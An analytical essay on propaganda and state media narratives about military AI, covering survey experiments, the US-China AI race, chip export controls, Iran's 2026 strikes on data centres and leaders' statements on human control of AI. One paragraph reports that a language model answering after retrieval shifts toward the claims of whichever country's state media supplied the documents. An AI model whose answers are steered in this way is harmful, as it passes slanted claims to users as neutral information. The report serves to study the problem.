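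That survey was not an experiment, so it can't rule out that timid students simply paid more attention in political classes. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang used an experiment and found that people who saw crude propaganda were less willing to protest but also thought worse of the government. A government may accept that lower opinion while it is strong but regret it in a crisis, when people who kept quiet out of fear see a chance to speak.

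This signal concerns control at home, unlike the costly signals that governments send one another. If a dozen Chinese outlets ran the same story about reckless American algorithms on the same morning, Chinese readers might learn mainly that the Party can still coordinate the press. The uniformity would not be evidence that Beijing fears the algorithms.

For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real nationalist videos from television dramas, official social media accounts and state newscasts. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and some of the hostility lasted for up to a week. The videos did not improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance.

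The videos produced hostility towards foreigners but no extra credit for the government. This matters for the mobilization reading, which lumps together several kinds of support. CCTV's cartoon of an American eagle attacking Persian cats might well have the same effect as the videos. The experiment did not settle whether angry viewers would also want more spent on the PLA.

Short videos can affect what people are willing to do, or at least what they tell researchers they will do. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* examines a Chinese bill about protecting "national sentiment". Around 100,000 people commented on the bill, compared with a median of 322 for government rules. During the consultation, videos supporting the bill flooded Douyin, China's version of TikTok, and many repeated very similar phrases. In an experiment with more than 2,000 participants, watching one or two of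 these one-minute videos cut willingness to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points. The videos worked by discouraging critics, so counting supporters would miss their effect.

### Chinese and American videos abroad

The largest test of how state media affect foreign audiences is also the most favourable to China. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Mattingly and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 19 countries on six continents, using real messages from the Chinese and American governments. According to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America’s*, one group watched four videos from CGTN, a second watched four from Voice of America and related American networks, a third watched two from each country, and a control group watched two nature films. All participants answered the same questions before and after watching.

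In the control group, 16% of people preferred China's political system to the American one. Among those who had watched the Chinese videos, 54% did, according to The Diplomat (2024). CSIS's *Chinese State Media Abroad More Effective Than Expected* reports that the American videos raised preference for the American political model by 8 points.

The Chinese state media videos shifted preferences nearly five times as far as the American videos, but they also had much more room to do so. If everyone who did not prefer the Chinese system preferred the American one, the American videos had only 16 points left to gain, and they gained half of them. The Chinese videos gained 38 of a possible 84 points, or 45%, so the two did about equally well as a share of what they could gain. CSIS similarly suggests that existing goodwill towards the United States may explain why the American videos had a smaller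 effect.

The videos promoted each country's political and economic system, mostly by praising it. They did not attack a rival's weapons, so the experiment cannot show whether foreigners would believe that American military AI is reckless. But viewers abroad responded strongly to a favourable picture of China, which makes it more plausible that Beijing presents itself as the responsible power on military AI to win foreign support, whether or not it fears American systems.

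State media can also reach foreign audiences through AI models. Li and colleagues, who compiled the large dataset of state media articles, tested how a language model answers questions about disputed territory after looking up documents. When the documents came from one country's state media, the model's answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets for foreigners had the strongest effect. A person who asks a chatbot about Maven might therefore get something close to Press TV's account without visiting Press TV, although nobody has run this test on military subjects.

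### What researchers have tested about AI

Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports the experiments closest to this subject, two survey experiments on Americans' views of autonomous weapons. Respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons became significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. They also became much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Earlier polls had found broad opposition, but they asked about the weapons without any context.

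Horowitz's finding directly supports the mobilization reading, at least for the United States. An official who wants money for autonomous weapons has good reason to talk about China's. But not every alarming story may work. Horowitz's respondents read that a rival was building the weapons, a plainer claim than most newspapers make, and few had strong opinions to begin with.

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults in which arguments about an AI race did little to change views on policy. Some respondents read a nationalist argument for American leadership in AI, others read about the dangers of an arms race or the common interests of humanity, and a control group read no argument. All were then asked about two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this risked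 making an arms race worse. The other was to work with China to avoid such a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. People's views on one policy were almost unrelated to their views on the other, so evidently many saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

The two American results are compatible because people may not have known that a rival has a weapon until they read the news, whereas an argument about a race requires them to reinterpret facts they already have. Both studies came before war reporting regularly covered AI targeting, so the effects could now be larger or smaller.

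The nearest equivalent in China, *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, found evidence that Russia's aggression influenced Chinese support for using military force. So foreign military news can affect what Chinese citizens want from their own army. But news of a new piece of targeting software may have less effect, because it is a much smaller event than a widely known invasion.

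Readers are also less able to check a story about software. Luo and Wang (2025), in *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the Chinese state has more freedom to shape stories about foreign and security affairs because citizens can't compare them with their own experience. They studied official posts, not readers' reactions. Readers might find a claim they can't check easier to believe, or they might ignore it because it doesn't affect them.

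Several questions that matter for this subject appear to be untested:

- whether stories about American military AI make people in China, Russia or Iran want their own armed forces to have more of it
- whether it matters if the rival's AI is described as reckless, superior or overrated
- whether such stories raise or lower support for an agreement to limit AI weapons
- whether readers respond differently to a ministry, a newspaper and an anonymous cartoon

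The most useful comparison for an analyst would be between stories that portray a rival's military AI as reckless, superior or overrated. Officials who want more military funding would probably rather call a rival's AI superior than overrated, since there is less need to spend against a weapon that doesn't work. If the "overrated" version lowered support for military spending, analysts would have less reason to read such stories as attempts to build that support. If about half of respondents support more spending, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would take about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 6,300 for three versions and a control group.

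### From a survey answer to a policy

Chinese respondents may not say what they think. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* compared direct questions with list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half the respondents get one extra, sensitive statement. If, for example, their average count is 2.6 and the other half's is 2.0, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but no one has revealed their own answer to it. Asked directly, more than 90% said they supported the Communist Party. The list experiments put support between 50% and 70%, which may still be too high.

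Exaggerated support damages an experiment less than an opinion poll. If both groups exaggerate equally, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare them, but not if the message itself makes people more careful, as a fierce official warning might. Researchers also have little room to measure an increase when nine in ten people already claim to approve. Weiss and Dafoe's respondents were at least willing to mark the government down over foreign policy, which suggests this subject is safer than the Party's right to rule.

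Participants also pay attention because researchers ask them to. At home they could scroll past the same video, or see so many like it that they stop noticing. Mattingly and Yao found that hostility stayed elevated for a week, which is long for the effect of one viewing but short compared with budgets and weapons programmes, which run for years. Repetition might sustain the effect or weaken it, and researchers can't tell which from one-off experiments.

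Finally, a change in public opinion affects policy only if it influences decision-makers. Congress votes on the American military budget, so public support for autonomous weapons could matter there, although few members are likely to win or lose a seat over targeting software. In China, opinion matters only to the extent that leaders worry about it. Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, and many governments now monitor what Chinese people write about their countries online, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. Its survey experiment in several countries in the region, including Australia, Singapore and the Philippines, tested whether outbursts of Chinese anger make foreigners more cautious. The effect was "apparently counterproductive". A campaign that angers the Chinese public may therefore harden opinion in the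 countries Beijing hoped to deter.

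## Do rivals act on what they read?

The escalation reading is about what governments do, so surveys of the public can't test it. For it to hold in a particular case, a story about a rival's AI must come before the rival arms, threatens or strikes. Someone with influence over that decision must know about the story. The story must also affect the decision in a way that the other government's weapons and official policies alone would not have. Internal papers could show who read what, but those on recent events are closed, so most of the evidence is about timing.

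### From the Third Offset to China's AI plan

Zeng's *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI* traces the sequence that best fits the idea of one country's words changing another's plans:

- **Late 2014:** Chuck Hagel, the US defence secretary, announced the Third Offset Strategy. Chinese strategists took it as a plan to use AI to strengthen American conventional deterrence, or to stay ahead of China and Russia.
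- **2016:** AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion. Later that year the White House published a report on the future of AI and a national plan for AI research. Many Chinese strategists thought Washington was turning AI into a national strategy.
- **July 2017:** China's State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country an AI superpower by 2030.

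Some foreign analysts found that the Chinese plan resembled the American papers in everything from its main goals to its detailed recommendations. The plan called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and made cooperation between military and civilian AI developers one of its six main tasks.

Official American statements about what the United States itself intended to do probably influenced Chinese policy here, and a Pentagon strategy usually comes with money. None of these statements was a news story or portrayed Chinese AI as a danger, so the sequence is better evidence for the security dilemma than for the escalation reading.

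The resemblance between the Chinese plan and the American papers suggests that the Chinese drafters had studied them. It is weaker evidence that China would have had no plan without them. Fear alone would more likely have produced countermeasures, but the State Council adopted much of the American programme for China's own economy.

AlphaGo, a civilian Go program, made AI a popular subject across China, well beyond the armed forces. The State Council's plan covered the economy and society as well as defence. It came more than two and a half years after Hagel announced the Third Offset, but less than a year after the White House papers. That breadth and timing fit AlphaGo and the largely civilian White House papers better than a Pentagon strategy. AlphaGo's match and the papers came in the same year, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

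China also had its own reasons for a national AI plan. Zeng mentions that Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016. An army research fund and China's national science foundation supported the much-cited 2016 article on AlphaGo's military uses, so the state was paying for such research before the plan existed. Several of the Chinese articles that stress the Third Offset date from 2017 or later, so their authors may have been explaining a decision leaders had already made. Most likely, China would have had some national AI plan anyway, and American policy affected its timing and contents.

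### The race story and the chip controls

American claims about Chinese AI are a better test, because many of them were exaggerated. Zeng cites press reports that business leaders at Davos warned in 2019 that China was winning the AI race, and that a former Pentagon software chief said in 2021 that it had already won. Meanwhile, Chinese military specialists were writing that China was behind. Zeng argues that such narratives led the Biden administration to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which sped up a real race.

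If Zeng is right, a false story produced a hostile policy, but Zeng doesn't test the link and cites a news report about the 2023 controls, which shows that they happened but not why. The dates are also inconclusive. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) dates the first cuts in chip exports to 2018, before the Davos warnings, but American magazines were already predicting a Chinese victory by then.

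Belief in an AI race with China has also accompanied quite different policies, so it evidently doesn't determine which chips officials will sell. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November he said Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to Reuters. Washington was then licensing sales to China of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, while blocking better ones, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions.

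It is unclear what to do about safety talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported in May that Bessent thought Beijing wanted to discuss limits only because the United States was ahead. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* describes a split among experts, some of whom think such talks require export controls at least as tight as before, while others think they require looser ones.

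Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further than Zeng. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the AI race between the United States and China began as a fiction. The race he had in mind is for superintelligence in the researchers' sense of the word, and for the permanent lead that it might bring. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief behind this race the "dominance doctrine". Its argument has three steps:

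1. Once AI can do AI research, the leading country's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as huge drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or defences that stop nuclear missiles.
3. It can then disarm its rivals at little cost and shut down their AI programmes.

Anyone who accepts all three steps will find coming second intolerable. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not reject them outright. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He calls the race itself a fiction, but someone can doubt that China had entered it and still agree that winning might matter a great deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,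 also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

China's military AI programmes are real. Its 2017 plan gave AI a role in military command, and the PLA issued thousands of procurement notices for AI in 2023 and 2024. But a request for software that finds American submarines is evidence of ordinary military competition, and provides little evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence.

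In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks before any other country does. The PLA's interest in targeting software might justify restricting China's access to chips, but it would be a poor reason for such a programme.

Some people who promote the race also stand to gain from it. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta competes with Chinese AI companies, so his statement fits the mobilization reading. So do the earlier counts, in which technology executives were prominent among those using the race to argue for change.

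However the controls came about, they prompted Beijing to strengthen its own chip industry, according to Small Wars Journal. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to "build out their own chip stack". The stories may have helped to produce the controls, but Beijing responded to the controls themselves, since the stories alone would have given it little reason to build chip factories.

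### Iran's list of American companies

Iran's conduct in 2026 looks at first like the clearest case of words leading to violence. Iranian forces struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Iran published a list of American companies in the region that it considered "legitimate targets". Small Wars Journal names Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and IBM, all of which have offices in the Gulf states or Israel, and links the threat to the Revolutionary Guards.

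The order of events is much less clear. The article appeared on 10 April, six weeks into the war, and gives no date for either the list or the strikes. It doesn't identify the outlet that published the list. Each possible order would mean something different:

- If the list came first, it was a warning that Iran partly carried out. Amazon was on it, and Amazon's buildings were hit. Later Iranian threats against companies would then deserve more belief.
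- If the strikes came first, the list helped to justify them. Calling a company a legitimate target is a legal claim, and it is useful after an attack on a civilian building.
- If some strikes came before the list and some after, it may have done both.

That does not rule out any of these, so the case does not prove that Iranian media prepared the way for the attacks. Amazon's notices about lost service and the original time stamp on the list would probably settle the matter.

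American and Israeli bombing began on 28 February, and the article describes the data centre strikes as part of Iran's response. A government under heavy air attack already has a reason to retaliate, whatever the press reports. Press TV's long article on Maven came out in September, too late to have contributed to the strikes.

A story may still have affected which targets Iran chose. Striking a data centre in revenge for an air raid makes sense only to someone who thinks technology companies are part of the American war effort. That is easy to argue for Palantir, which makes Maven, but much harder for an IBM office. Iran did not have to invent the connection, since American officials were publicly praising AI's role in the campaign by mid-March. The target list has not been dated, but if it came after those remarks, American officials' boasts about their own AI may have influenced the choice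 of targets more than anything Iranian outlets wrote.

Small Wars Journal also treats Iran's strikes on Qatari gas facilities as an attack on AI, because Qatar produces 38% of the world's helium and chip factories need helium for cooling. The helium shortage was real, but it is doubtful that Iran's motive was to attack AI. Gas facilities and the Strait of Hormuz are obvious targets for a country that wants to raise its enemies' energy prices, so Iran would have had reason to hit them even if nobody had ever used AI in war.

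### What Trump and Xi agreed about human control

In 2026, China and the United States set up talks on AI and said they agreed about some of its dangers, despite months of American talk of a race and Chinese stories about reckless American algorithms.

The phrase "human control" was already familiar from November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden, meeting in Peru, both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that they still disagreed about chip exports. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already thought the policy was sensible, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it.

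Before his September 2026 summit with Xi, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. On the morning of the talks, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares the post with the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, in which Trump said the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. The White House had not published an account by the next morning. The ministry's text is probably a paraphrase, since it has Trump saying "AI" and he had written "Super Intelligence" hours earlier.

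The table shows how the two sides described human control that autumn.

| Date | Source | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Chinese foreign ministry | Written | AI in general "must be kept under human control" |
| 26 September | Xinhua's list of outcomes | Written | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with nothing on human control |
| 10 November | Bessent, speech in New York | Prepared remarks | Keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology" |
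| 19 November | Xinhua on the Shenzhen meeting | Written | AI in general should always remain under human control |
| 20 November | Bessent on CNBC | Spoken | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter a good deal in an accident involving military AI, but Xinhua's text does not mention military AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* confirms that both governments announced the AI safety channel, and reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

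The same two announcements show that one side's account of an agreement can go further than the other's. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry had said only that it respected the American wording, and Xinhua's list used "AI" throughout.

Bessent's claim in November needs similar care. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which appeared on the Chinese government's website, reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It attributes the proposal that the countries ensure human control of AI only to Xi, and that proposal doesn't mention armed forces. Trump's reported remarks concern relations in general and Taiwan.

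Bessent gave three very different versions of the agreement's limits in one interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any" military decisions, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should be launched without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first limit, but might well satisfy the third if a general had ordered the wider operation. A commander who approves Maven's suggestions after a few seconds would satisfy all three.

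Voice of America reported the agreement in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Its headline used the administration's new term, as the September order would suggest. But VOA also reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, a detail that officials who wanted a simple success story would probably have left out. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

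No public text defines a major operation or what counts as human involvement, and none provides for checking compliance or responding to cheating. Bessent may have described a real understanding accurately, since leaders do agree on things they leave out of communiqués, but outsiders have no wording to hold either government to. The agreement resembles the nuclear statement of 2024, in which each side promised something it already claimed to do.

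Even so, the autumn talks are evidence against a simple version of the escalation reading, because hostile coverage earlier in the year did not stop the two governments from creating a dialogue and a channel for incidents. State media seem to have followed policy here rather than driven it. When the leaders met in September, Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) included Xi's case for cooperation on AI in its opening highlights.

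By 20 September the press had reported that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship, and within a week the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But the presidents had decided in May to hold talks on AI, and American officials had known about the ship since the spring. If the episode influenced the agreement, the near miss itself probably mattered more than the reporting on it. Worry about a rival's reactions can also make a government more careful, as it did with Reagan after the war scare of 1983.

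The restraint was limited. Trump was still rejecting global regulation during the Shenzhen meeting, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said in the speech covered by *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the countries kept competing for supremacy.

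### Do arms races lead to war?

Even when stories help to start an arms race, war may not follow. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) compared 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war (82%), compared with only three of the other 71 (4%).

Critics found a problem with how Wallace counted the cases behind this large gap. He treated each pair of enemies in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of the 23. Paul Diehl counted such wars differently in 1983, used another measure of arms races, and found almost no relationship between arms races and war.

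Later researchers started from rivalries instead of disputes. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison identified arms races between long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have military disputes and to go to war. This result is the most relevant to the United States and China, which are already rivals, and is a reason to take an AI race seriously.

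A link between arms races and war doesn't prove that the arms caused the wars. Governments also buy weapons because they expect to fight, so the danger of war can cause the arms race. The American–Soviet arms race, the longest between nuclear powers, never led to direct war between the two countries. Studies of this link identify arms races mainly from military spending and the size of armed forces, so better targeting software on an army's existing drones might hardly register.

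Rendall and colleagues describe three ways in which an AI race could make war more likely. Automation could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Because AI is hard to count, both sides might believe they would win. A country that feared falling permanently behind might attack while it still could, perhaps by striking the rival's data centres.

They also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war over it less likely. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI. No past war can test these arguments directly, because the technology does not yet exist.

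None of the studies of past arms races measured what state media wrote about the rival. Such stories could have a small effect on the risk of war, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of war over a decade is 10% with an arms race and 4% without one. If the chance of an arms race is 50%, the overall risk of war is 7%. A media campaign that raised the chance of an arms race to 55% would raise the risk of war to 7.3%, while an official decision that made the arms race certain would raise it to 10%.
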